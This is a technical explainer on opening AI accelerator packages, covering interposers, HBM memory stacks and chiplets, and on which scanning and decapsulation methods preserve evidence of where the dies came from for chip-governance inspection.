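# Opening advanced AI accelerator packages: separating interposers, memory stacks and chiplets, and what evidence of origin survives

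## What an AI accelerator package contains and how it is assembled

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia or AMD data-center GPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The part mounted on the server board, often called a chip, is a package containing several dies. A die is a single piece of silicon that has been cut from a wafer and carries a circuit. Some of the dies compute and others store data, and different companies may have made them in different countries. Very little of this is visible from outside, where the package has metal or bare silicon on top and a grid of solder balls underneath.

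Engineers open packages to find faults, study a competitor's design or look for security weaknesses. An inspector opens them to find out where the dies came from. Export controls on advanced chips and proposals for international limits on AI computing both depend on someone being able to check this. Every way of opening a package destroys some of it, so the inspector has to know beforehand where each part is.

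### From the lid to the solder balls

The package of Nvidia's GH100, a Hopper-generation GPU, is 58.40 mm long, 55.20 mm wide and 5.48 mm thick and holds six memory stacks, according to *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings. AMD's MI300X package is larger but slightly thinner, at 76.8 by 72.0 by 4.9 mm in TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, and holds eight memory stacks.

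The top of a package takes one of two forms, and Hu, Liang and colleagues describe both in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper on CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the packaging family of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In a lid-type package, a lid covers all the dies, and a thin layer of heat-conducting material, called a thermal interface material, fills the space between the lid and the silicon. In a ring-type package, a stiff frame around the edge keeps the package flat and leaves the middle open for a heat sink. The thermal interface material can be a gel, a film or a metal. *3.5D Advanced Packaging Enabling Heterogenous Integration of HPC and AI Accelerators*, by AMD engineers, describes a metal one in the MI300X package.

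The dies are below that, surrounded and separated by molding compound, which is epoxy filled with silica particles. The logic dies, which do the computing, are in the middle, and the memory stacks sit close to their edges to keep the wires short. *Extremely Large 3.5D Heterogeneous Integration for the Next-Generation Packaging Technology* describes a large test package that Lee, Nam and colleagues built at Samsung, in which neighboring dies were only 60 micrometers (µm) apart, about the width of a hair.

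Each die stands on microbumps, tiny solder-tipped metal joints. A 25 by 19 mm logic die in the Samsung package had about 170,000 of them. Underfill, a polymer applied as a liquid and then hardened, fills the space around the bumps. The microbumps land on the interposer, a thin layer whose wiring connects the dies sideways. Metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals and power straight down through it. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, by Yip, Tsai and colleagues, describes tests of silicon interposers 100 µm and 50 µm thick at the chip designer MediaTek. Larger solder joints called C4 bumps, surrounded by their own underfill, connect the interposer to the substrate, a small multilayer circuit board. Solder balls under the substrate join the package to the server board.

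Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D and the stacking of one die on another 3D. Both kinds of package can contain silicon that neither computes nor stores data. One of MediaTek's two designs had blank filler dies where memory stacks would otherwise have gone, and some AMD packages contain plain structural silicon for stiffness. Counting the pieces of silicon visible from above can therefore give the wrong number of working dies.

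The logic die normally lies face down, with its front toward the interposer. The front is the side on which the factory built the transistors and wiring, and the back is plain silicon. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) explains that these terms follow the designer's point of view, so a chip soldered down by its front has its back exposed. An analyst who takes off the lid therefore sees bare silicon, with the transistors and wiring on the far side, against the microbumps. Samsung's engineers grind the package top until the backs of all the dies show, which leaves logic dies and memory stacks about level. Since a memory stack of that generation is 720 µm tall, an unstacked logic die beside it should be roughly 0.7 mm thick, which is the distance from the exposed back to the circuitry.

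Not every die faces down. Samsung's test package included a logic die made of two dies bonded face to face, and in such a pair the lower die faces up.

### Silicon interposers and their replacements

*TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) distinguishes the three versions of CoWoS by what the interposer is made of. CoWoS-S uses one continuous piece of silicon. CoWoS-R uses layers of polymer and copper wiring. CoWoS-L combines such wiring with small embedded pieces of silicon, called bridges, where two dies need dense connections.

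The newer versions were introduced to allow larger interposers. A lithography machine can print at most about 830 mm² at once, an area the industry calls one reticle. TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make a bigger silicon interposer, and a single defect can spoil the whole piece. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page puts the limit for CoWoS-S at 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm², and recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for larger sizes. CoWoS-R has been in volume production since 2023 and CoWoS-L since 2024. AMD had used CoWoS-S for years but moved to CoWoS-L with its MI455X, according to *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, an article on the server-hardware news site ServeTheHome.

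A CoWoS-S interposer is a single object that an analyst may be able to remove whole. The CoWoS-L test interposer of Hu and colleagues measured 43 by 58 mm and contained more than ten bridges set in molding compound, with copper posts running through the compound beside them. Each bridge is a separate piece of silicon with its own origin. To remove the molding compound on top of the package, an analyst wants a treatment that strips polymer but spares silicon. Such a treatment should leave a CoWoS-S interposer intact but attack the body of a CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L interposer.

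### Memory stacks

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thinned memory dies on a base die, which connects them to the interposer. Through-silicon vias (TSVs) run up through the stack. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (Lee, Park and colleagues) gives the dimensions of an HBM3 stack from SK hynix, the Korean company whose memory is in the GH100. The stack had eight memory dies and was 720 µm tall. The base die measured 10.8 by 9.8 mm and the memory dies 10.5 by 9.5 mm, with 15 µm between adjacent dies. The eight gaps total 120 µm, a sixth of the stack's height.

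Manufacturers keep adding dies to memory stacks, but the height limit has risen only slightly, so the dies have become thinner. DIGITIMES reports that the standard allowed 720 µm through the HBM3E generation and 775 µm for HBM4, with 825 to 900 µm under discussion for later ones. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives 30 to 50 µm as the typical thickness of a memory die, and SK hynix had to make its dies 40 percent thinner to go from eight layers to twelve. The Samsung HBM3E stack in TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) has 13 dies, twelve for memory and one base.

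The assembler must fill the gaps between dies, and can do so in two ways. The first uses a laminated film (thermal compression with non-conductive film). The assembler puts a sheet of polymer between the dies, then presses and heats them so that the film melts and glues them together. Samsung uses this method and has reduced the gap to 7 µm. The second is molded underfill, in which the assembler stacks all the dies, melts all the solder in one pass, and then forces liquid molding compound into the gaps. The compound SK hynix uses is 77 percent filler, with no particle larger than 3 µm.

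SK hynix prefers the second method because it needs no pressure during stacking and leaves room for more metal bumps, which conduct heat. In its own comparison, memory dies in molded stacks ran 14 °C cooler than dies in film stacks under the same workload. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports instead that the film has the lower thermal resistance, but it consists of notes taken live at a company talk, so the measured comparison is the better guide.

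The material in the gaps may also help identify who stacked the memory. Around the time of HBM3E, SK hynix described itself as the only company using molded underfill. This would still be weak evidence, because SK hynix itself used film until HBM2 and a competitor could switch to molded underfill.

### Joints without solder

A hybrid bond directly joins the copper pads of two dies and the insulator around the pads, with no bumps or filling in between. The assembler places one die on the other at room temperature, then heats them above 200 °C to bond copper to copper and oxide to oxide.

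*Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMD's MI300A combines hybrid bonds and microbumps. Hybrid bonds attach the compute dies to larger input/output dies beneath them, and microbumps attach those larger dies to a silicon interposer. TrendForce reports an industry expectation that hybrid bonding will enter HBM stacks gradually, starting in the second half of 2026 or in 2027.

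Joint spacing within a package varies by a factor of more than a hundred. The distances below are pitches, measured from the center of one joint to the center of the next.

| Joint | Pitch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Solder balls, substrate to server board | 1.0 mm | Yip and colleagues |
| C4 bumps, interposer to substrate | 150 µm | Yip and colleagues |
| Microbumps under an HBM base die | 73 µm at the closest | Lee and colleagues (Samsung) |
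| Microbumps in CoWoS generally | about 30 to 60 µm | Hu and colleagues |
| Hybrid bonds in the MI300A | 9 µm | Smith and colleagues |
| Hybrid bonds in a test package | 4 µm | Lee and colleagues (Samsung) |

### The order of assembly

CoWoS-L is a "chip last" process, meaning the manufacturer builds the interposer before attaching any dies to it. Lee and colleagues at Samsung used the same order and describe the steps in detail.

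The team glued a whole wafer of interposers to a glass carrier, then ground and etched the back of the silicon until the ends of the TSVs were exposed, leaving a layer 110 µm thick. After forming the lower bumps and moving the wafer to a second carrier, they flipped the dies, placed them on their pads and melted the solder. Capillary action drew underfill beneath the dies, a vacuum removed the bubbles, and heat under pressure cured it. The team covered everything with molding compound, then removed enough to expose the backs of the dies again. They sawed the wafer into modules, soldered each module to a substrate, ran the second underfill beneath it, glued on the stiffener and attached the solder balls. The order varies a little. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC's original process thins the interposer after the dies are attached.

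### Why the steps do not run backward

An inspector cannot lift the dies off simply by heating the package until the solder melts, because the polymer around the solder stays solid. Molding compound is a thermosetting plastic, which curing hardens permanently. Heat does soften it somewhat, at between 152 and 186 °C for three resins that Lee and colleagues at SK hynix compared. Those temperatures are well below the solder's melting point, but a softened thermoset still does not flow. Underfill behaves in much the same way.

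Heat also strains the package because its layers expand by different amounts. Yip and colleagues give the expansion of the silicon interposer as about 4 parts per million per degree, against about 15 for the substrate and 20 for the underfill between them. If the layers could move freely, heating a package with a 50 mm interposer by 200 °C would move the substrate under each end of the interposer about 55 µm further outward than the silicon, while the C4 joints in Samsung's package averaged only 67 µm tall. Because the underfill holds the layers together, the package bends instead and stress collects at the corners. One of MediaTek's two designs cracked there after 200 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, and the cracks could continue into the substrate. After 1,000 cycles, 27 of Samsung's 30 packages had cracked underfill and failed inspection, although they still worked electrically. These were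 durability tests, not attempts to open packages, but they suggest that a package under strain may break somewhere other than at the joint an inspector wants to undo.

Grinding leaves the silicon so thin that a 110 µm interposer or a 40 µm memory die could not have survived assembly unsupported. A carrier held the wafer during thinning, and polymer has supported the parts since, so an inspector who strips the polymer also removes their support.

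The last difficulty is reaching the microbumps under the dies. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues opened an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older CoWoS accelerator. They rejected acid because, although it dissolves molding compound quickly, it often corrodes the microbumps and the substrate. They instead used a jet of oxygen plasma, which cleared the compound from above and from the slot between the GPU and the memory, down to the interposer. The plasma could not free the dies because too little of it got into the narrow gap beneath them. An ion beam or a saw can reach the bumps, but only by cutting through the package.

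### What an inspector wants to know

Provenance evidence is any mark, record or physical feature that indicates who made a die or package, or where, when or by which process it was made. Some of it is on the lid, and some is in the die wiring that faces the interposer. The evidence an inspector can collect depends on how far the package is opened and what the inspector is trying to find out.

The dies in a single package can come from different manufacturers. The P100 that Biswas and colleagues opened combined a GPU die from TSMC with memory from Samsung. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (Noor, Kottur and colleagues, 2023) explains that this sort of packaging lets a designer put dies from different foundries and technology generations on one interposer, and another company may assemble the package. The brand on the outside therefore doesn't identify who made each die or who assembled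 the package.

Another question is which process, or generation of manufacturing technology, was used to make the die. This too can differ within a package. The MI455X has eight compute dies made on TSMC's N2 process, stacked on larger dies made on the older N3P. Analysts can identify the process by examining the silicon. TechInsights, for example, extracted a memory die from the GH100 package and identified it as a product of SK hynix's D1z process. Few companies can run the most advanced processes, so identifying the process shortens the list of possible makers, but it does not reveal the factory or the date.

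The hardest question, in a system where chipmakers have to report their output, is whether the maker declared producing the chip. Suppose a factory reports ten thousand wafers but makes eleven thousand. The dies from the extra thousand have the same design, process and transistors as the rest, so an inspector can't tell them apart with a microscope. To catch them, the inspector needs the factory's records and an identifier on the individual die or package, such as a serial number or lot code, to look up in those records. The identifier must still be legible after the package is opened.

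## Scans of the unopened package

Opening a package destroys the arrangement of its parts, so an inspector should record that arrangement first. X-rays, ultrasound, heat and infrared light can each reveal some of the inside without cutting. The analyst can also use the record to see how deep each layer lies and decide where to cut. ZEISS, which makes X-ray microscopes, reports that guiding the cuts with a 3D scan reduced preparation and analysis from days to hours. The inspector also has to read any electronic identifiers before opening the package, while the chip still works.

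### X-ray tomography

X-ray computed tomography (CT) gives the most complete view. The package turns between an X-ray source and a detector, which records a shadow image at each angle. A computer combines the images into a three-dimensional map made of small cubes called voxels. Copper and solder absorb X-rays strongly and show up clearly, while polymers and oxides have poor contrast.

The detail in the map depends largely on how close the object can be placed to the X-ray source. The X-rays spread out in a cone, so the magnification equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to object. A wide package must be placed farther away so that it doesn't hit the source as it turns. AMD's MI300X package is 72 mm across its shorter side, so the source must be at least 36 mm from the axis of rotation. For a piece 2 mm wide, that distance can be about 1 mm.

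Pixel count also limits resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument at the US standards institute NIST with a detector about 2,000 pixels wide. If a detector like that imaged the whole MI300X at once, each pixel would cover 36 µm. Microbumps in CoWoS packages are about 30 to 60 µm apart, so they would blur together.

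Analysts therefore scan the whole package coarsely and then zoom in on small regions. *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray* (Gelb, Gul and colleagues, 2026) describes an Applied Materials instrument that can zoom to a resolution of about 0.35 µm. It can also do laminography, which views a large flat object from a limited range of angles instead of turning it fully. Laminography is faster and delivers a smaller X-ray dose, but its cross-sections are less sharp, which makes thin layers harder to count.

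A ZEISS workflow needs only one wide scan and one fine scan of a 2.5D package, and a neural network supplies the missing resolution. The result is probably good enough for finding a fault, but an inspector collecting evidence should be more careful, because the added detail is inferred.

*Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of a sample of the Nvidia P100. Even at 0.7 µm, the scan showed the microbumps and TSVs but not the fine wiring in the interposer. The large C4 bumps also caused beam hardening, in which dense metal filters out the weaker X-rays and false shading appears around the bumps. Yahyaei and colleagues recommend that a feature be two to three times larger than the resolution for reliable interpretation.

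Published resolution figures vary, and sample size probably explains much of the difference. Lin and Landin give about 50 nm for the finest type of CT in *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, a white paper from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher. Fonseca and colleagues put most commercial tools at 300 nm to 1 µm and see no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm outside a synchrotron. The coarser images of a memory stack in *Novel Metrology Solution for Advanced Packaging* (Zschech and Yun, 2017) were non-destructive, but the finest came from a small extracted sample.

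### Memory stacks and hybrid bonds

*Revealing the Invisible* (Dreier and Hållstedt, 2025) reports some of the most detailed scans of the kinds of joints found in AI accelerators. Dreier and Hållstedt, who work at the X-ray source maker Excillum, scanned an HBM stack and a desktop processor with hybrid bonds.

| Object | Scan time | Voxel size | What was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stack | 30 seconds | 2.6 µm | Overall structure, bump alignment, missing bumps |
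| HBM stack | 75 minutes | 0.6 µm | 5 µm TSVs, voids inside 20 µm microbumps |
| HBM stack | 6.25 hours | 0.4 µm | Internal structure of TSVs, contact pads and microbumps |
| AMD Ryzen 7 5800X3D | 6 hours | 0.3 µm | Individual hybrid bonds |

Hållstedt's *Metrology for hybrid bonds, microbumps and TSVs in advanced packaging* identifies the memory as an eight-layer stack from an Nvidia GV100. Comet's *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* reports that analysts used software to measure 1,275 microbumps and 1,680 voids in the 75-minute scan. Such scans can also show whether the TSVs line up and how far a die has shifted sideways. These offsets presumably vary between stacks, so a stored scan might help an inspector recognize the same package later, but this would need testing.

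The hybrid bonds in the Ryzen were 1.5 µm wide and 9 µm apart, the same pitch as in AMD's MI300A accelerator. The scan showed which positions had no connection. Finer bonds will be harder to image. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) show bonds 1.6 µm apart in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* and warn that X-ray imaging becomes slow and dose-limited as features approach the submicron range.

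Dreier and Hållstedt explain that scans this fine normally require sawing out a piece a few millimeters wide. They call this preparation simple, which it is for a failure analyst, but it does not leave the package intact.

In *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory*, Chalise and Cahill (2023) used a more ordinary scan, with 1 µm pixels, to examine an HBM2 stack from a graphics card. They had already separated the stack from the package. They counted four memory dies on a base die. The top memory die was about 120 µm thick, the others 75 to 80 µm and the base die 150 µm, with 65 µm between dies. The edges of the layers were indistinct, so each thickness was uncertain by 5 µm. TSVs were clear in the top and base dies but smeared in the middle ones. The layers add up to about 760 µm, which is compatible with a caliper measurement of 700 µm for the whole stack, accurate to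 100 µm.

### Flattening a warped scan

Large packages are rarely completely flat. Analysts usually view a CT scan one flat slice at a time, and in a bent package a single slice shows one layer in the middle and a different one at the edges. Memory dies are 30 to 50 µm thick, so a bow of 100 µm would make a slice cross about two of them.

*Solving the Warpage Challenge* (2026) describes a way to correct warpage in software. The software fits a smooth curved surface to the warped structure, calculates the deformation that would flatten that surface, and applies it to the whole scan. In tests on flip-chip pin grid array packages, which have pins instead of solder balls, the correction separated the layers more clearly and made power rails and connections easier to see.

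The method still depends on small enough voxels, since flattening cannot separate layers that the scan has blurred together. The tests also do not establish how well it works on a package with stacked memory. An inspector who uses it should keep the original scan, because the software changes the measured positions of the parts.

### Ultrasound

Acoustic microscopy is good at finding defects in polymer that CT tends to miss. The instrument sends ultrasound into the package and records echoes from the boundaries between materials with different acoustic properties. Air reflects nearly all the sound, so a thin crack or a void stands out, but it also hides whatever is beneath it.

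In acoustic microscopy, higher frequencies give finer detail but do not reach as deep. Lin and Landin give a resolution of about 50 µm at 10 to 50 MHz, 10 to 30 µm at 100 to 300 MHz, and 0.5 to 1 µm above 500 MHz. A memory stack is about 700 µm tall, so the frequencies able to resolve a microbump probably cannot reach the bottom dies. Areas dense with metal also image poorly. Woychik and colleagues call acoustic microscopy the main tool for finding voids in hybrid bonds, but say noise and weak contrast degrade its images at fine pitch.

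Scanning the unopened package is worth doing even though it doesn't identify the manufacturer, because a used accelerator may already have cracks. Most of Samsung's test packages had cracks after repeated heating and cooling. A map of existing cracks shows where the package might split and helps the inspector tell old damage from new.

### Heat and magnetic fields

Lock-in thermography finds spots that give off heat in a powered device. The analyst varies the current at a steady rate while an infrared camera records the surface temperature rising and falling at the same rate. Heat from a deeper spot arrives later, and this delay, the phase lag, gives an estimate of depth. For heat moving straight up through a uniform material, the lag in radians is

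φ = z √(πf / D)

where z is the depth, f the frequency of the heating and D the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through the material.

At 10 Hz, heat from under 0.7 mm of solid silicon would lag by about 24 degrees of phase. In a memory stack, the polymer between the dies slows the heat. Chalise and Cahill estimated a thermal conductivity of 7 watts per meter-kelvin up through the whole stack, compared with 140 along the memory dies. If the heat capacities are similar, the lag from the same depth rises to about 110 degrees. An analyst who doesn't know the layers can therefore get the depth badly wrong.

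The principle works in stacked chips. *Lock-in thermal laser stimulation for non-destructive failure localization in 3-D devices* describes a variant in which a laser supplies the heat. The researchers used it to locate a short circuit in a stack of four chips and confirmed the result by physical analysis.

Thermography mostly detects faults, which limits its use for questions of origin. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) compared a faulty iPhone processor package with a working one. Thermography showed a clear hot spot in the faulty package but no measurable signal from the working one. They then placed a diamond sensor on each package to map the magnetic field of a 100-microampere current, which revealed current paths in both. Magnetic imaging may therefore be more useful on a working accelerator, though they have yet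 to try it on HBM or 2.5D packages.

Even specialists with access to design data find memory stacks difficult to analyze. *ISTFA 2025 System in Package (SIP) User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) summarizes a session on multi-die packages at the 2025 International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (ISTFA). Wen Qiu of AMD, one of the organizers, led a discussion of how to locate defects precisely in stacked HBM dies without preparing the sample. Another organizer, Chandu Tanukonda of Intel, stressed that analysts need the test and assembly data for every component. Participants wanted standard design features that would make analysis easier, and closer cooperation among vendors, universities and engineers.

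A brief meeting report can't prove that no good method exists. In *Case studies of accurate fault localization in advanced packages*, Nair Gourikutty, Alton and colleagues (2021) had already traced a broken connection in a 2.5D package to the die's metal just past a microbump, without cutting into the package. Still, the discussion suggests that engineers at the companies designing these packages had no routine equivalent for HBM. An outside inspector would have less information than these engineers.

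### Infrared light through silicon

Silicon is largely transparent to infrared light with wavelengths longer than about 1 µm. A camera sensitive to this light can therefore photograph the circuitry through the back of a die. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* proposes doing this while the chip is still on its circuit board. The wavelength limits the resolution to roughly half a micrometer at best, which is enough to recognize large blocks of memory and logic but not to measure modern transistors.

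The metal lid on many accelerators blocks the view entirely. Ring-type packages have no lid, but in a stack the upper die's wiring hides the dies below. The method may also stop working on future chips. *Innovative Thermal Approaches to Fault Isolation in Three-Dimensional Semiconductor Structures* (Chinone and Tominaga, 2025) notes that manufacturers plan to move power wiring to the back of the die, where it will block optical access to the transistors.

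### Whether X-rays damage the chip

X-rays can leave trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers. This can change data stored in flash memory. In DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, it can shorten the time a cell holds its charge. HBM loses its contents without power, so the main concern with X-raying it is lasting damage.

In *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories*, Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues x-rayed flash chips of the kinds that US accident investigators recover. Normal inspection and CT scans changed no data. In one type of chip, the first errors appeared at 250 to 450 gray (Gy), a unit of absorbed radiation. At the dose rates they measured, an hour-long CT scan would deliver up to about 160 Gy, so the margin was not large. The other type was more sensitive. A 0.3 mm copper filter cut the dose rate by a factor of about 20.

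The figures for DRAM are much less consistent. In *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly* (SMT007 Magazine, 2025), Gupta, Chng and colleagues say that safe limits are not readily available. In their tests at Intel, DRAM mounted on a processor package had no errors after 3.5 Gy, three times the memory maker's limit, but they warn that its long-term reliability may still suffer. An older table in *Minimising radiation doses* puts the threshold for DRAM at 150 to 500 Gy, more than a hundred times that maker's limit.

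The maker's limit is presumably cautious, but inspection can easily exceed it. Half an hour of ordinary X-ray imaging delivered about 15 Gy in Sharma and colleagues' setup. Bisgin and colleagues classify CT as destructive for this reason and did it last. An inspector who will cut the package open anyway can accept the dose. If the accelerator must go back to its owner in working order, the inspector should agree on a limit beforehand and use a filter, even though Gupta and colleagues found that copper filters made the images much worse.

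### What a scan leaves unsettled

No scan of a closed package can currently measure the transistors of an advanced chip. Lin and Landin recommend electron microscopy for connections smaller than 10 nm. Fonseca and colleagues achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, but on a chip from the much older 130 nm generation, and only after thinning it to 3.3 µm of circuitry on 8.6 µm of silicon. The best reported resolution from synchrotrons, large facilities that produce very intense X-rays, is 4 nm. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used a synchrotron to map a 16 nm chip with 27 nm voxels, but the layers remained ambiguous in depth.

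Scans also cannot reveal most markings on the dies. Manufacturers typically form these markings in the die's thin metal layers, among other metal, and the scan of the P100 could not resolve even the wiring of its interposer.

A scan may support a match with a package of known origin if the inspector has a reference scan, but it often won't identify the maker alone. The HBM standard fixes the bump layout under the stack so that memory from different companies fits the same interposer. The spacing between dies is a more promising clue, at 7 µm for Samsung and 15 µm for SK hynix's HBM3. But with the 5 µm uncertainty in Chalise and Cahill's scan, the two ranges would overlap. Telling them apart would require a finer scan and probably sawing the package.

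## Controlled tests of removing lids, molding compound and underfill

After the scans, the inspector removes the lid, then the molding compound around the dies, and then, if possible, the underfill beneath them. The methods come from failure analysis, the branch of engineering that determines why chips fail. Failure analysts need to expose a fault without altering it, so they have tested their methods for side effects, and an inspector can use the results.

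### Taking off the lid

Some packages have no lid to remove. A ring-type package leaves the silicon exposed, and AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* describes products that ship without a lid so that the heat sink can touch the die directly.

In packages with a lid, glue around the rim attaches the lid to the substrate, and thermal interface material attaches it to the dies with varying strength. If that material is a grease, the glue holds the lid on almost by itself. The electronics site xDevs published a design for a tool that opens Intel desktop processors of this kind. The tool holds the substrate still and slowly pushes the lid sideways until the silicone glue shears and the lid lifts off.

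Epoxy glue is less predictable. Microchip's *Heat Sink Removal Procedure* warns customers that removing a heat sink can accidentally pull off the lid. But in *Delidding FPGA*, a thread on a forum for Altera chips, BD28 complained of an epoxy bond so strong that it delayed a destructive analysis. An Intel employee advised heating the lid to about 100 °C, which softens the glue and the thermal interface material, then sliding a blade between the lid and substrate while the package is still hot.

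Warming a package from 20 to 100 °C should do little harm, since its layers expand less than half as much as they would in the 200 °C rise considered earlier. The blade is probably the greater danger, because it can go in too far and hit the dies or the small components around them.

Soldered lids are harder to remove. *Solder TIM* explains that manufacturers use indium and its alloys between the die and lid in both CPUs and GPUs. They first have to coat the silicon with metals that the solder will stick to. *Cross-Sectional imaging of Soft Indium Solder Thermal Interface Materials with Thermal Cycling* (Kurish, Kulkarni and Zhang, 2026) describes test samples coated with thin layers of titanium, nickel-vanadium and gold. The result is a continuous metal joint from the lid to the back of the die, so prying up the lid also pulls on the silicon. HotHardware's *Thinking Of Delidding Your Brand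 New AMD Ryzen Processor* reports that the overclocker Der8auer ruined two processors with soldered lids before making a third attempt. AMD's MI300X accelerator also has a metal thermal interface, so it probably presents the same difficulty.

Melting the solder avoids most of the force needed to remove the lid. Pure indium melts at about 157 °C and the usual tin-silver-copper solder at about 220 °C, so between those temperatures the lid comes loose while the bumps stay solid. Packages often go through soldering steps above 240 °C after the manufacturer attaches the lid, so they should tolerate one more heating. However, some molding compounds start to soften at around 152 °C, so the inspector should lift the lid straight up, without dragging it across dies that sit in softened plastic.

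The alternative is to mill the lid away. Milling doesn't pull up on the dies, but it destroys the lid and any markings on it, so the inspector has to photograph the lid first. The cutter can also hit the silicon. It moves in a flat plane, so if the package bows by 100 µm, the cutter may reach one die while metal still covers another. Shih and Duh (2008), in *Decapsulation Method for Flip Chips with Ceramics in Microelectronic Packaging*, warn that manual grinding easily damages solder bumps and can crush a thin chip. They instead used heat and chemicals on chips mounted on ceramic.

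A logic die can survive a shallow cut into its back because the circuitry is roughly 0.7 mm further down. Texas Instruments' *AFE7950-SP* (2024) describes radiation tests for which engineers removed the devices' lids and thinned the silicon to about 50 µm. In *Impacts of Substrate Thinning on FPGA Performance and Reliability*, machining disturbed the silicon crystal to a depth of only about 1 µm, and polishing removed the disturbed layer. Test circuits on the thinned chips ran about 0.5 percent slower. Memory stacks leave less margin for a cut, because even the top die of the stack that Chalise and Cahill scanned was only about 120 µm thick.

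None of these examples involved a large accelerator, where a single lid may sit on eight memory stacks as well as the compute dies. The lid helps keep such a package flat. Removing it may make the package bow more than it did in the scan, so the inspector should measure its shape again before cutting deeper.

### What removes molding compound

Molding compound is difficult to remove cleanly because it is a mixture. It contains 10 to 30 percent epoxy and 70 to 90 percent silica by weight, according to Tang's 2014 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *MIP Plasma Decapsulation of Copper-wired Semiconductor Devices for Failure Analysis*. Destroying only the epoxy leaves most of the material behind, but a treatment that dissolves the silica will usually attack the die as well, since the die consists of silicon and related compounds.

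The traditional way to remove molding compound is with hot nitric acid, alone or mixed with sulfuric acid. The acid breaks down the epoxy, and the loosened silica washes away. An ordinary package takes a few minutes. This worked well when the wires inside packages were gold, which the acid does not attack, but manufacturers have increasingly switched to copper, which it corrodes. Cooling the acid reduces the corrosion but makes the process about ten times slower. Even at 20 °C, the acid in Tang's comparison ate through the palladium coating on some wires and reached the copper beneath.

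Prolonged heat hardens the epoxy further, so the acid needs more time and does more damage to the metal. Tang observed this in packages that had been through durability tests. The same may be true of an accelerator that has run hot in a data center for years, and an inspector will rarely know its history.

Analysts still use acid where they can protect the metal. ASM International's *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing* (2026), the program of a conference session, lists a method from Analog Devices that combines acid with aluminum tape to preserve copper in a small package. A 2.5D package has copper and solder almost everywhere, so protecting all of it would be much harder.

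Milling removes epoxy and silica equally well. In *Selective Die Exposure in Multi-Chip Modules Using Mechanical Milling Technique* (2026), Prambita and Bilog, also at Analog Devices, milled the compound off selected dies and found no change in the modules' electrical behavior. But a mill can't clean out a gap as narrow as the 60 µm between dies in Samsung's test package.

A laser also removes both materials, and very quickly. Tang used one to open a cavity in a package 5.5 mm wide in 30 seconds, but stopped about 150 µm above the die because the beam damages silicon, metal and passivation, the thin protective layer, often silicon nitride, that covers a die's wiring. Failure analysts in a discussion reported by ASM International also agreed on working out a safe depth beforehand and keeping the beam off the die. Phoulady, Mahyari and colleagues note that fast methods can also roughen surfaces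 and redeposit material, which makes electron microscope images harder to interpret.

Reactive ion etching is gentler in some respects. The analyst puts the package in a vacuum chamber and uses radio waves to turn a low-pressure gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive atoms. An oxygen plasma burns off the epoxy but leaves the silica, which blocks further etching. A single package can take several hours to several days. Carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) speeds this up by supplying fluorine, which turns silica into a gas but does the same to silicon and silicon nitride. The ions can also disturb the chip's electrical behavior, and EAG's *Microwave Induced Plasma Decapsulation* (2023) adds that long etches can heat the sample.

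Tang's solution was a microwave-induced plasma. A pillbox-shaped copper cavity concentrates microwaves on a narrow tube carrying argon with about 2 percent oxygen. The plasma forms in the tube at atmospheric pressure, and the gas then blows onto the package, 0.6 to 2 cm below. The gas takes up to a millisecond to get there. The density of ions and electrons falls at least a hundredfold in the first 10 microseconds, but the oxygen atoms last about 2 milliseconds, so the package receives a dense stream of reactive oxygen and almost no ions.

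The jet etches a circle about 4 mm across, and a motorized stage moves the package beneath it. Under the conditions Tang recommends, the package as a whole stays at about 100 °C, but the surface under the jet reaches about 250 °C, which is hot enough to melt ordinary lead-free solder. Microbumps reportedly changed little in later tests, so operators can evidently manage the heat, but the jet is still a possible cause of any misshapen bump an inspector finds.

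### The cycle of etching and washing

Oxygen plasma removes the epoxy near the surface and leaves the silica as a white crust. The silica particles stick together, so the gas doesn't blow them away. Tang explains that manufacturers add a chemical to bind the silica to the epoxy, and that it probably leaves the particles bonded to each other once the epoxy is gone. As the crust thickens, less oxygen reaches the epoxy underneath and the etching slows.

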